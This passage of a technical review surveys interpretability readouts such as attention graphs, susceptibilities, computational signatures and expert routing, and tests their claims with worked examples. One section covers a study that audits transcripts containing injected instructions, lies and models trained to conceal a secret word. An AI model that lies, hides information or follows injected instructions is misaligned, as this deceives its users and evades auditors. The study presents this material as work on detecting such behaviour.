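Summaries like these omit which tokens received the attention. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) keeps this information by treating a text as a graph. Each token is a node, and two tokens are linked if any head's attention weight between them exceeds 0.05. The link carries the weights from all heads and layers, which is 1,024 numbers for Llama-2-7B. Each node starts with the token's attention weights to itself and can also include its activations from one layer.

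A graph neural network then updates every token's vector from those of the tokens it attended to, a procedure called message passing:

$$h_t^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{up}_k\Big(h_t^{(k)},\; \sum_{s} \mathrm{msg}_k\big(h_t^{(k)},\, h_s^{(k)},\, \alpha_{t,s},\, p_{t,s}\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha_{t,s}$ is the list of attention weights on the link, $p_{t,s}$ marks whether token $s$ belongs to the prompt or the answer, and $\mathrm{up}_k$ and $\mathrm{msg}_k$ are small trained networks. An average or a maximum can replace the sum.

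In a simplified version, each token has a single number, and the message it receives from another token is the attention weight times that token's number. Two tokens attend to the same two earlier tokens, whose numbers are 0.9 and 0.1. The first gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.3, so it receives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.57. The second gives them weights of 0.3 and 0.6, so it receives 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.33. Both tokens have the same largest weight and the same entropy, so Kerce's 163-number vector could not separate them by these weights. After a second round, each token's number also depends on what those earlier tokens attended to.

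Frasca and colleagues tested single tokens in answers to questions about documents (NQ) and in news summaries (CNN), and whole answers on three other datasets. Movies requires the model to recall facts, Winobias to work out whom a pronoun refers to without relying on gender stereotypes, and Math to solve arithmetic problems. The table gives AUCs.

| Detector | NQ, tokens | CNN, tokens | Movies, answers | Winobias, answers | Math, answers |
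|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 0.498 | 0.544 | 0.586 | 0.645 | 0.545 |
| Best activation probe | 0.730 | 0.713 | 0.770 | 0.766 | 0.781 |
| Best earlier attention method | 0.719 | 0.744 | 0.730 | 0.741 | 0.736 |
| Graph with attention | 0.748 | 0.754 | 0.803 | 0.704 | 0.765 |
| Graph with attention and activations | 0.722 | 0.709 | 0.797 | 0.778 | 0.808 |

The gains over output probabilities exceed 0.2 for single tokens, but output probabilities barely beat chance there. The attention graph beats the best other detector by 0.018 on NQ and 0.010 on CNN. Adding activations makes both results worse. Frasca and colleagues suggest that attention already carries most of the useful signal when the answer is in the documents, and that adding activations then makes the network more likely to learn accidental patterns. The network could in principle ignore the activations, so the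 drop comes from learning with limited data and doesn't show that activations contain less information.

Combining the two signals beats the best single-signal detector by 0.012 on Winobias and 0.027 on Math. Using last-layer activations raises the Math result further, to 0.817.

Removing the links stops message passing, so the network processes each token's own features separately. This lowered the AUC on CNN from 0.754 to 0.708, but on Math only from 0.817 to 0.806. The Math result is still above the best activation probe's 0.781, so most of the improvement over the probe there doesn't require the graph. On NQ, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001 to include weaker links increased the average number of links from about 15,000 to 198,000 but didn't improve detection.

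The graph's advantage was less clear on new data. A network trained on NQ had an AUC of 0.641 on CNN, lower than Lookback Lens's 0.686. When the training and test datasets were swapped, the network did better, with 0.655 against 0.620 for Lookback Lens.

Message passing produces a learned vector for every token, and training shapes these vectors to separate hallucinated from supported text. Clustering them would therefore probably recover degrees of risk rather than computational modes. Two tokens that the language model processes in entirely different ways can end up close together if both are likely to be wrong, and two that it processes in the same way can end up far apart if only one is. A network trained to predict something other than the hallucination label, such as the effect of ablating a head, might be more suitable for finding modes.

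### Choosing which tokens to explain

*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (September 2026) compares the main families of signals on a different task, choosing which tokens to explain. A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activation at one token in a short paragraph, and is trained to write paragraphs from which a second model can reconstruct the activation. Each paragraph takes about 130 tokens to generate, so writing one for every position in a long transcript is impractical for auditors. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues generated 4.7 million explanations for transcripts with injected instructions, lies or concealed words, and had another model judge whether each explanation mentioned the threat.

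They then tested 13 signals at every token: four from the next-token prediction, four from attention and five from the activations. They used four datasets, each with two or four models, for a total of 14 combinations of dataset and model. An activation signal was the best predictor in 11 combinations and an attention signal in the other 3, so the next-token prediction signals were never best. The highest AUC was 0.796, and the median over all signals was 0.584.

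The researchers also converted the signals to ranks, so that none would dominate because of its scale, and averaged them in pairs. For each dataset, they chose the best pair on some transcripts and tested it on others. The table gives AUCs computed within each transcript and then averaged across transcripts. The taboo models are copies of the four models, trained to hint at a secret word without saying it.

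| Dataset | Selected pair | AUC | Gain over the best single signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | Two attention signals | 0.761 | 0.106 |
| Tensor Trust | Activation and attention | 0.567 | 0.031 |
| Liars' Bench | Activation and attention | 0.541 | 0.084 |
| Taboo models | Two activation signals | 0.775 | 0.053 |

All four pairs beat the best single signal by more than chance would explain. But only two combine different kinds of measurement, and those two have the lowest AUCs. On Liars' Bench, the gain of 0.084 raises the AUC from 0.457, slightly worse than chance, to 0.541. A second measurement of the same kind can evidently be just as useful as one of a different kind.

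Torrielli and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, a classifier trained on a token's position and its place in the conversation, such as whether it belongs to the user's message or the reply. It takes no measurements from inside the model. Over all positions, it beat the best single signal in 12 of the 14 combinations. With eight explanations selected per transcript, in the ten combinations where relevant explanations were uncommon, 49% of the classifier's selections were relevant, compared with 39% for the selected pairs of signals and 19% for random positions. The comparison is somewhat unequal because the researchers trained the classifier on labelled positions, while for the signals they fitted only a direction and, for pairs, a fixed weighting.

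The activation signals contain information beyond structure, since their predictions hardly changed when the researchers compared only tokens from similar positions and the same part of a conversation. A classifier given both the structure and the signals might therefore outperform one given either alone.

Whether a high value of a signal marked a relevant or an irrelevant token depended on the threat. In the taboo models, uncertain predictions marked relevant positions, where the secret word would otherwise go. They marked irrelevant positions in OpenPromptInjection because the injected instructions were fluent and easy to predict. Eight of the 13 signals reversed their usual direction in at least 5 of the 14 combinations. A classifier can learn the direction from the labels each time, but because the direction changes, high entropy or concentrated attention has no fixed meaning as a description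 of how the model works.

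## Tokens described by how every attention head responds

Researchers who combine different kinds of measurements, as Kerce did with probabilities and entropies, must decide how much each kind should count. They can instead take the same measurement on every part of a model and stack the results into one vector. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (January 2026) did this with susceptibilities, which relate each attention head's weights to the model's loss on a single token. They used a model with 14 million parameters and found 510 clusters among 780,000 tokens.

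### One number per head

Take a context $x$ and the token $y$ that comes next in the text. The loss on that token is $\ell_{xy}(w) = -\ln p(y \mid x, w)$, where $w$ stands for the model's weights, and $L(w)$ is the average loss over all text. Now suppose that the weights of one head $C$ move slightly away from their trained values $w^*$ while all others stay fixed. The average loss usually rises, and this rise is the head's observable, $\phi_C(w) = L(w) - L(w^*)$. The loss on the particular token may rise by more than the average, rise by less, or fall. The susceptibility measures whether the two changes go together:

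$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big]$$

The covariance is computed across many nearby settings of the head's weights. Here is an invented example with three equally likely settings and three possible continuations of "The capital of Peru is".

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in average loss | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | |
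| Loss on "Lima" minus average loss | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.02 |
| Loss on "located" minus average loss | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Loss on "not" minus average loss | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The rise in average loss has a mean of 0.2, and the row for "Lima" has a mean of 0.4. The covariance is therefore

$$\frac{(-0.1)(-0.3) + 0 \times 0 + (0.1)(0.3)}{3} = 0.02$$

and the susceptibility is −0.02. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, who introduced the measure, interpret a negative value as a sign that the head helps to predict the token, because changes that damage the head's work hurt this token especially. A positive value suggests that the head works against the token. The sign is only meaningful relative to the head's average over many tokens, since part of the number is the same for every token.

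The name comes from physics, where a susceptibility is a material's response to an outside field. Here the "field" is a small increase in how often the token occurs in the data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) explains that a covariance measures the response because such an increase makes settings with a high loss on the token less likely. If the increase multiplies the probability of each setting in the example by $e^{-0.1 d}$, where $d$ is the value in the row for "Lima", the mean rise in average loss falls from 0.200 to 0.198, a change of 0.1 times the susceptibility.

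They also tested the idea on a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers and tended to give higher scores to long, heavily formatted ones. They used susceptibilities to weight each training example, aiming to raise accuracy on questions where the plainer answer was right and lower it where the fancier one was right. After retraining, accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on the first kind of question and fell by 14.0 on the second. The covariances thus predicted the direction of the response, although the observables here were losses on test questions, not observables on attention heads.

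### Sampling nearby weights

Nobody can try every nearby setting, so Gordon and colleagues drew samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step moves the weights slightly downhill on the loss for a small batch of text, pulls them back towards their trained values and adds random noise. In the long run, the procedure visits settings with a probability roughly proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-n\beta\, L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|w - w^*\|^2\Big)$$

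where $L_n$ is the loss on a sample of text, $n\beta$ controls how strongly the procedure avoids high loss, and $\gamma$ controls how close it stays to the trained weights. For each component, they ran four chains and took 100 samples from each, with 55 steps between samples, or about 22,000 steps in all. They had to repeat this for every component because only its own weights may move.

The estimator that Baker and colleagues give isn't exactly a covariance. It takes the head's observable from samples in which only that head moves, but it takes the token's average excess loss from samples in which all the weights move. Writing $d$ for the excess loss $\ell_{xy} - L$, this gives

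$$\hat\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}_C[\phi_C, d] + \bar\phi_C\,(\bar d_{\text{all}} - \bar d_C)$$

If moving one head changes the token's average excess loss only a little, the second term has nearly the same pattern over tokens for every head, apart from a scale factor. This may be one reason different heads give such similar values. In Baker and colleagues' model, which has two layers of eight heads, the first principal component explained 95% of the variance in one layer and 99% in the other. Gordon and colleagues report 71% for their model. They standardised each component's values and then subtracted each token's average over the components, which removes most of the shared part.

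The small remaining differences can still be informative. In Baker and colleagues' model, the second principal component explained less than 2% of the variance in either layer, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from the other heads. This circuit continues sequences that have already appeared in the text, and earlier work identified it partly by ablation. The result held in four separately trained models. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) plots the tokens of a 3-million-parameter model using the same kind of vector, with one number for each of 16 heads.

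Gordon and colleagues mainly study Pythia-14M, the smallest in a family of open models, and describe each token with 32 numbers, one per component. They call the components attention heads, but Pythia-14M has only 24 heads. The other eight are probably its six feed-forward blocks and the two matrices that convert tokens into vectors and back. Counting this way also gives the right total for all five larger models they studied. Pythia-410M, for example, has 384 heads and 24 feed-forward blocks, which together with the two matrices make up the 410 components they list. The numbers therefore probably cover more than attention, although each feed-forward block gets only one number, the same as a single head.

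### Patterns in the text

Gordon and colleagues also have a theory of why clusters should form. It uses a table with one column for every context and one row for every possible next token, where each entry is the probability that the token follows that context in real text. A singular value decomposition splits the table into patterns, called data modes, each linking a set of contexts to a set of continuations.

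Their example has three equally common contexts that end in a full stop. A capitalised word always comes after the first and a newline always comes after the second. After the third, suppose the two are equally likely:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & \tfrac12 \\ 0 & 1 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

This table has two modes. The shared mode links all three contexts to both continuations. The contrast mode sets the first context and capitals against the second context and newlines, and does not involve the third context.

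The propensity $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ is the context's weight on mode $\alpha$ times the token's weight on mode $\beta$. Their definitions give these values for the example:

| Context and next token | Both on shared | Both on contrast | Context on shared, token on contrast | Context on contrast, token on shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, capital | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Second, newline | 0.71 | 0.87 | −0.71 | −0.87 |
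| Third, capital | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Third, newline | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 0 |

A token's vector of susceptibilities is then a weighted sum:

$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar\chi$$

Here $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ lists the responses of all the components to one pair of modes, and $\bar\chi$ is a constant that makes the average over tokens zero. The propensities depend only on the text. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar propensities and, because the sum is linear, similar susceptibilities. The converse doesn't hold, because two tokens that differ only on a mode to which the model doesn't respond also have similar susceptibilities.

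The formula is an identity, and a similar one would hold for any other way of dividing the table into basic patterns. It explains clusters only if the model responds strongly to a fairly small number of these particular modes. Researchers can't test this directly because they don't know the full table for real text. The simplest version of the theory, in which a cluster forms around one mode shared by the context and the token, also doesn't fully work in the example. The first two rows are identical in the columns where the context and the token are on the same mode, so only the mixed terms distinguish a capital from a newline. In Pythia-14M, capitals and newlines after full stops do fall into different clusters.

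Computational modes belong to a particular model, while data modes would be the same if no model had ever been trained on the text. Two models could learn the same pattern in the data through different mechanisms, and one mechanism could serve several patterns. For example, a model might complete "The capital of Peru is" by recalling the answer or by copying it from an earlier sentence. The response vectors $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ depend on the model, so susceptibility clusters could reflect such differences in mechanism, but the theory mainly predicts that the clusters will follow patterns in the text.

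### From 780,000 tokens to 510 clusters

Gordon and colleagues took 60,000 tokens, each with its context, from each of 13 parts of the Pile, a large collection that includes code, scientific papers, court opinions and emails. They linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, with heavier links between closer tokens. They then looked for groups with low conductance, which is the share of a group's links that lead out of it:

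$$\mathrm{Cond}(S) = \frac{w(S, \bar S)}{\min(\mathrm{vol}(S), \mathrm{vol}(\bar S))}$$

where $w(S,\bar S)$ is the total weight of the links between $S$ and the rest of the graph, and $\mathrm{vol}(S)$ adds up the link weights of every token in $S$. If the links inside a group have a total weight of 45 and the links leaving it have a total of 10, the volume is 2 × 45 + 10 = 100, because each inner link counts at both ends. The conductance is 0.1. A small random set has a conductance close to 1.

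The algorithm starts at a random token and simulates a walk along the links, occasionally jumping back to the start. It ranks tokens by how often the walk visits them, then cuts the ranking where conductance is lowest. If the resulting group includes nearly every token the walk reached, the start lay in a dense region without clear boundaries, and the algorithm sets those tokens aside. It also discards groups of fewer than 20 tokens. It repeats the process from new starting points until almost no tokens are left. Unlike k-means, it doesn't need the number of clusters in advance.

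The 510 clusters had an average of 976 members and together contained about 498,000 tokens, or 64% of the total. A language model wrote a label for each cluster, and the researchers checked the labels. They also examined 30 random members from each of twelve clusters. In seven of these clusters, more than 90% of the sampled members fitted a single theme, and the share was below 75% in only one.

Some clusters separate uses of the same token. The asterisk falls into two clusters when it means multiplication and into another when it marks italic text. Other clusters join different tokens with the same function, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, or the letters h, u, y, o and w when they are variables after a multiplication sign. A description of processing should do both. But as with the colons that followed different expert paths, the type of document or the preceding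 token could explain some of the separation. Opening and closing quotation marks also fall into separate clusters, and since they appear in the same documents, the preceding token is the more likely of the two explanations in their case.

The clusters are also less varied than the number 510 suggests. More than 100 of the labels mention the same source, a set of computer-generated maths problems that supplied one thirteenth of the tokens. Its fixed wording ("Let", "Suppose", "Collect the terms") produces many tight clusters. Several other clusters have almost the same label, such as those for "and" in scientific lists.

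The researchers tested whether the sampling matters by setting $n\beta$ to zero, so that the weights moved at random around their trained values regardless of the loss. This gave 288 clusters averaging 567 members, which together covered only 21% of the tokens. The clusters also contained a narrower range of tokens, and opening and closing quotation marks were no longer separated. The loss therefore contributes something that random noise doesn't. The researchers did not cluster the tokens using one component or a small subset of them, so it isn't clear how much the full vector adds beyond its best part. They also did not run the same algorithm on raw activations.

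### What the match with sparse autoencoders validates

Sparse-autoencoder features come from activations, so they offer a partly independent comparison. No suitable autoencoders existed for Pythia-14M, so Gordon and colleagues used autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M, with 32,768 features in each of three middle layers. They counted a feature as active on a token if its activation was at least 0.1 and among the top 10% within a 60-token window. They then sampled up to 30 tokens from each cluster and counted a feature as a match if it was active on at least 80% of them. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (51%) had a match. When they checked each matched feature on 20 other random clusters, it was usually active on less than 5% of the tokens.

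The result shows that many clusters correspond to something a different method can find in a related model. It doesn't show that the clusters are ways of processing, since a sparse autoencoder itself describes what an activation contains. A group containing only "States" after "United" will probably match a feature however the group was found. More than four fifths of the clusters labelled as fixed two-word phrases have a match. Only one of the six clusters that the paper lists as its main examples of different tokens joined by function has a match (the exponents 4 to 7 in algebra), so the comparison gives the least support to the clusters that look most like computational modes.

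A match also doesn't mean that the feature and the cluster have the same meaning. Feature 1074 in layer 3 matches "Let" at the start of maths problems, "usepackage" in LaTeX documents, part of a function name in computer code, and two other clusters. The check on 20 random clusters would usually miss this because it would include none of the other four. A more informative control would be to build groups from the same tokens in randomly chosen contexts and count how many of these groups match a feature.

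The clusters without a match aren't necessarily wrong. The two models differ, the comparison covers only three layers, and each token belongs to only one cluster but can be described by several features.

### Larger models and remaining limits

Gordon and colleagues also computed susceptibilities for the same tokens in five larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The clusters from Pythia-14M had conductances well below 1 in all five, so their members remained close together. But all the models were trained on the same text with the same vocabulary, and any group that shares a token might pass this test. Clustering the tokens by the larger models' own susceptibilities gave only 241 to 358 clusters. The researchers suggest this is because sampling is harder in larger models and distances become noisier when vectors have hundreds of entries.

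An advantage of the vectors is that every number has the same definition in terms of loss, but measuring them takes a great deal of computation. Baker and colleagues spent about $2,000 to measure all the heads of Pythia-410M at one point in training and about $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B. The logit lens and attention weights need only an ordinary run of the model.

The samples may also be further from the trained model than the theory assumes. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that standard sampling settings in Pythia-1B moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. Settings strict enough to preserve the predictions gave samples that reflected only the pull towards the trained weights, not the loss. They built a sampler that stays among weights that preserve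 the predictions, and compared the curvature of the loss around each component with the effect of intervening on that component during a bracket-matching task. Changes in the two over training had a median correlation of 0.51, but most of this was a trend shared by the whole model. Because they measured curvature rather than susceptibilities, this is only indirect evidence about the clusters.

Susceptibilities also depend on which token comes next in the text, even if the model gave it a low probability. In the first example, "Lima", "located" and "not" each have their own value, although the model computes all three probabilities in the same pass. A cluster therefore describes how the model's components relate to a given continuation, rather than a single route by which the model processes the context. Kerce's vector, by contrast, is meant to follow the model's prediction.

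The method changes weights and measures the effect on the loss, so it is closer to an intervention than most readouts. But no one has tested whether ablating a head with strongly negative values in one cluster raises the loss on that cluster's tokens more than on other tokens. In their small model, Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between a token's susceptibility and the change in its loss after ablation. They take this to mean susceptibilities contain information that ablation misses. It could also mean susceptibilities are a poor guide to which heads matter for a prediction.

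## Internal signatures of whole answers

A susceptibility vector describes one token, but a way of processing could also persist through a whole answer. A model explaining why the sky is blue might compute differently when it reasons by analogy than when it sets out causes in order. *Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content*, a 2026 LessWrong post, tests this idea by describing each answer with one vector of internal measurements, called a computational signature, and checking whether the vector reveals how the model reasoned. The study is small and exploratory, and covers one model, Llama 3.2 3B, with apparently 15 to 20 answers for each style of reasoning.

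### Four groups of measurements

The first group contains output statistics, such as the entropy of the next-token prediction. The second describes how the attention heads distribute their weights, and the third describes how the key-value cache changes while the model writes. The fourth consists of principal components of the residual stream.

The key-value cache stores the keys and values that attention heads have computed for earlier tokens, so the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) shows that the cache is an exact internal state, meaning that the model, given the cache and the newest token, makes the same prediction as if it had reprocessed the whole text.

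These groups overlap. The model computes keys and values from the residual stream, so the full stream, across all layers and positions, contains all the information in the cache. If the cache measurements work better than the residual-stream ones, it must be because of how the author summarised each.

### Three sets of prompts

In each of three runs, the author wrote system prompts (instructions that come before the user's request) asking for five styles of reasoning, and gave the model simple topics such as how to ride a bike. The author then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to identify the style from the signature, and always tested it on topics that were not in its training data. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

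Two comparisons used only the text. Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger language model, read the answers without labels and named the style. In the third run, the author also trained a classifier on word counts, with extra weight for words that occur in few of the texts (TF-IDF). The dashes mark overall figures missing from the post.

| Run | Styles | Signature | Claude Opus 4.6 | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
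| 1 | Analytical, creative, uncertain, confident, emotional | 76% | 60% | – |
| 2 | Structured, associative, deliberative, compressed, pedagogical | 93% | 91% | – |
| 3 | Linear, analogical, Socratic, contrastive, dialectical | about 70% | – | 68% |

In run 1, output statistics were the most useful group, with 57% accuracy on their own, compared with 48% for attention and 41% for the cache. Claude recognised every analytical and creative answer but only 7% of the uncertain ones. It mistook most uncertain and confident answers for analytical ones. The signature distinguished confident from uncertain answers 76.7% of the time, mostly through entropy and the top token's probability.

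Some prompts in run 2 led to headings and other formatting that made the styles easy to see in the text, so for run 3 the author told the model to write flowing paragraphs in every style. The signature's accuracy fell, and the useful measurements changed. Dropping the cache group now lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points, while dropping the output statistics lowered it by 1.

In run 3, the signature identified about 65% of Socratic answers, compared with 45% for word counts and 28% for Claude. Word counts did better on contrastive answers, identifying 95% compared with the signature's 60%, because words such as "however" made the style easy to identify. The reported percentages are consistent with about 20 answers per style, so the signature identified roughly 13 Socratic answers and word counts 9, and this is the most favourable of the post's five comparisons.

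### When extra measurements hurt

The author next trained a small neural network to place answers in the same style close together and answers in different styles far apart, which is called a contrastive projection. The silhouette score measures how well this works. If $a_i$ is the average distance from answer $i$ to the others in its group, and $b_i$ is the average distance to the nearest other group, then

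$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

An answer with distances of 4 and 5 scores 0.2. A score near 1 means the groups are compact and far apart, and a negative score means an answer lies closer to another group than to its own.

With all the measurements, the projection raised the average silhouette from near 0 to 0.18, which is still weak separation. The post gives a silhouette of 0.939 for analogical answers. If that figure comes from the same projection and the groups are equally large, the other four styles average $(5 \times 0.18 - 0.939)/4 \approx -0.01$, so nearly all the separation would come from the analogical answers.

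Labelling each answer by its nearest neighbours was 63% accurate with the full set of measurements and 73% accurate with only the attention and cache measurements (366 numbers, about a fifth of the total). Adding the output statistics lowered accuracy, and adding the residual-stream components lowered it further.

A small example shows how extra measurements can do this. Suppose an unlabelled answer has a value of 0 on the one useful measurement, a Socratic answer has 1 and a linear answer has 3. The squared distances are 1 and 9, so the Socratic answer is nearer. Now add an irrelevant measurement on which the three answers happen to have the values 0, 4 and 1:

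$$1^2 + 4^2 = 17, \qquad 3^2 + 1^2 = 10$$

The linear answer is now nearer, although nothing about the reasoning has changed.

The problem grows with the number of irrelevant measurements. If they are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, each adds a random amount with mean 0 and variance 12 to the gap between the two squared distances. A hundred of them add an amount with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1200} \approx 35$, while the useful gap is 8. The wrong neighbour would be nearer about 41% of the time.

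The study measured distances after a learned projection, which could in principle ignore useless inputs. But a network with about 1,800 inputs, trained on roughly 100 answers, can't reliably learn which inputs to ignore. The same problem may explain why Frasca and colleagues got worse results on two datasets when they added activations to their attention graph.

The ten-point difference is uncertain because it corresponds to about ten answers. If the smaller set fixed 20 errors and introduced 10 new ones, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 10% of the time. The author also chose the smaller set after seeing which groups mattered on the same answers. The comparison doesn't show that combining attention with the cache helps, because the post doesn't report results for either group alone with this method. The cache alone reached 64% on the same styles in another analysis,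 but possibly with a different classifier.

### Temperature and swapped instructions

The author ran two further tests to see what the groups respond to. In one, the author varied only the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. Output statistics distinguished answers written at 0.3 from those written at 0.9 with 90% accuracy, while the cache measurements were at chance. In the other, the author varied the style, and the cache measurements reached 64% accuracy while the output statistics were near chance.

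Every prediction depends on the cache through attention, so the author's conclusion that the groups are functionally independent systems is too strong. Temperature acts after the model has computed its logits, so it can affect the cache only through the choice of tokens, and its effect should be clearest in the output statistics. The test does show that no group is the most informative for every question, so researchers need to choose readouts according to the question.

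The other test checked whether the classifier was simply detecting the system prompt, which the cache also stores. The model received a Socratic system prompt followed by a user request for linear exposition. It followed the user's request, and the classifier could not distinguish these answers from ordinary linear ones (50%, which is chance with two options). This is reasonable evidence that the classifier wasn't detecting the stored prompt, although a sample this small could miss a weak effect. But the answers also read as linear, so the test can't show whether the classifier detects how the model reasoned or how the text is written. Running one fixed text through the model after different system prompts would remove the differences in wording.

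### Independence from the text

A commenter on the post objected that training a classifier to distinguish two kinds of prompt doesn't show that it picks out anything independent of meaning. The author replied that the classifier works on new topics and that methods based on the text do worse. But the accuracies cited for Claude and for word counts are for Socratic answers only. Over all five styles, word counts came within two points of the signature.

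The author tried to resolve this near-tie by training the contrastive projection separately on internal measurements, sentence embeddings (vectors meant to represent a text's meaning) and word counts. Accuracy on new topics was 78%, 48% and 14%, respectively. The word-count network fitted its training texts perfectly but did worse than chance on new topics, although the other classifier had reached 68% accuracy using word counts. The projection was evidently a poor way to use word counts, so its failure doesn't show that the text lacks the information.

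Two other results offered as proof of independence have similar problems. A regression that predicted the internal measurements from the text had a median $R^2$ of −1.11, so its squared error was 2.11 times that of always guessing the average. Unrelated text would give an $R^2$ near 0 if the regression were well fitted, so a value this negative mainly indicates overfitting. Adding semantic features to the internal ones corrected five errors and introduced four. If the two sets held separate information about the style, combining them should work better than using either alone.

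The most direct measure counts against the post's title. Across all pairs of answers, the distance between signatures had a correlation of 0.40 with the distance between meanings, whereas orthogonal representations would have a correlation near 0. The post acknowledges in a footnote that topic explains more of the variation in the raw signatures than style does, and it limits the claim to what remains after the projection. But the author trained that projection to group answers by style across topics, which favors discarding information about topic. Independence from topic is therefore partly a result of the training, and it doesn't imply independence from wording.

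Length could also explain part of the result, because measurements of how a cache changes depend on how much the model writes. The post describes no correction for length. In *Persona Intensity Produces a Dose-Response Shift in KV-Cache Spectral Shape*, a study of three models, asking for a stronger persona appeared to change the cache strongly, and 9 of 16 comparisons survived a standard correction for length. That correction assumes that length affects the cache in the same way in every group, and without that assumption every AUC fell below 0.55. In a later analysis, one measure of the cache's shape still rose with the strength of the persona, so cache measurements may still be useful.

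The author tried three sets of styles, several combinations of measurements, linear and nonlinear projections, and more than one classifier, which makes chance findings more likely. *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (Korun, 2026) describes an entropy measure that seemed to separate groups robustly with 15 prompts in each, but no longer did with 30.

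There is some evidence that the signatures generalise. Networks trained on one run matched 76% of pedagogical answers to the Socratic style of another run, and 85% of dialectical answers to the deliberative style. Related styles probably also share wording, and the post doesn't report how well word counts alone would make these matches. The author describes the samples as small and plans a replication on an 8-billion-parameter model. For now, the study supports the claim that internal measurements can identify a requested style on new topics and may do so for some styles that are hard to recognise from the text, which is narrower than the claim in its title.

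### What averaging removes

Describing an answer with one vector requires pooling measurements over its tokens, usually by averaging, as J64 does over a run. Averaging discards order, so it hides changes within an answer. If the model starts using an expert halfway through four tokens, with gate weights of 0, 0, 0.8 and 0.8, the average is 0.4, the same as for an expert with a weight of 0.4 throughout. Averaging also makes rare events hard to detect. A weight of 0.5 at a single token adds only 0.0005 to the average over 1,000 tokens. Properties that persist throughout an answer, such as language or topic, are preserved well.

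Reading the measurements only at selected tokens avoids some of this loss. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sampled 64 answers per question from mixture-of-experts models and checked whether answers with similar expert routing reached the same conclusion. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, routing averaged over 16 randomly chosen tokens scored about 0, but routing averaged over the 16 tokens starting at the final-answer marker scored 0.54 to 0.86 on three datasets.

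Much of that score may reflect the answer's words, because the 16 tokens usually include the start of the answer. Routing in the shallowest tenth of the layers was almost as useful for choosing an answer as routing in all layers, and Li and colleagues found that early routing depends heavily on word identity. In the stricter test, which uses only the routing while the model writes the marker, choosing the answer whose routing was most like that of the others was right 71.1% of the time, compared with 66.3% for a random choice and 73.9% with the 16-token window. So the routing contains some information about the answer before the model writes it. That information reflects agreement among the sampled answers rather than truth, since the method did worse than a random choice when most of them were wrong.

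Software patches have no such marker, so in *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit*, Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026) located the important tokens by their probability. They studied gpt-oss agents that repair real software over many steps, with four attempts per task. After each attempt, they passed the finished patch through the model once and computed a routing fingerprint, which is each expert's share of the total gate weight over a set of tokens. The fingerprint uses the same expert usage that R64 is estimated from, but taken over all layers and rescaled to add up to 1.

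To compare two fingerprints, they added up the smaller of the two shares for each expert and divided by the sum of the larger shares. The score ranges from 0, for fingerprints with no expert in common, to 1, for identical fingerprints.

The researchers call the least probable quarter of a patch's tokens its decision tokens. Suppose the other three-quarters of every patch is routine syntax that uses the same experts, and two patches use entirely different experts for their decision tokens. Their similarity is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6 over the whole patch but 0 over the decision tokens, which are the ones that matter.

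Each attempt's score was its average similarity to the other attempts at the same task. The table shows how well this score ranked successful attempts above failed ones for each choice of tokens in the fingerprint.

| Tokens | AUC |
|---|---|
| Decision tokens (least probable quarter) | 0.657 |
| Whole patch | 0.639 |
| Random quarter | 0.634 |
| Evenly spaced quarter | 0.620 |
| Most probable quarter | 0.616 |

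A random quarter of the tokens did no better than the whole patch, so the gain comes from which tokens the fingerprint includes, not from using fewer. The gain is only 0.018, though, and the researchers chose a quarter partly because it did best among the fractions they tried.

The explanation is also uncertain. Fingerprints from different attempts were less alike at predictable tokens (average similarity 0.56) than at decision tokens (0.65). If shared syntax hid the important differences, they should have been more alike at predictable tokens. Predictable tokens may instead add differences unrelated to success, like the irrelevant measurements in the distance example. In a separate test that ranked alternative edits at a single step, reading only the decision tokens raised the AUC from 0.59 to 0.69 for shorter edits. For longer edits, where averaging should be most harmful, both readings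 scored 0.52.

The best tokens to read also depend on the question. The first 64 tokens of a long output identified its task and situation better than decision tokens did (0.98 against 0.93), but were no better than chance at ranking successful edits above failed ones. Pooling over a whole action classified it as inspecting code, running tests or writing a patch with 94% accuracy, against 75% for always guessing the most common type.

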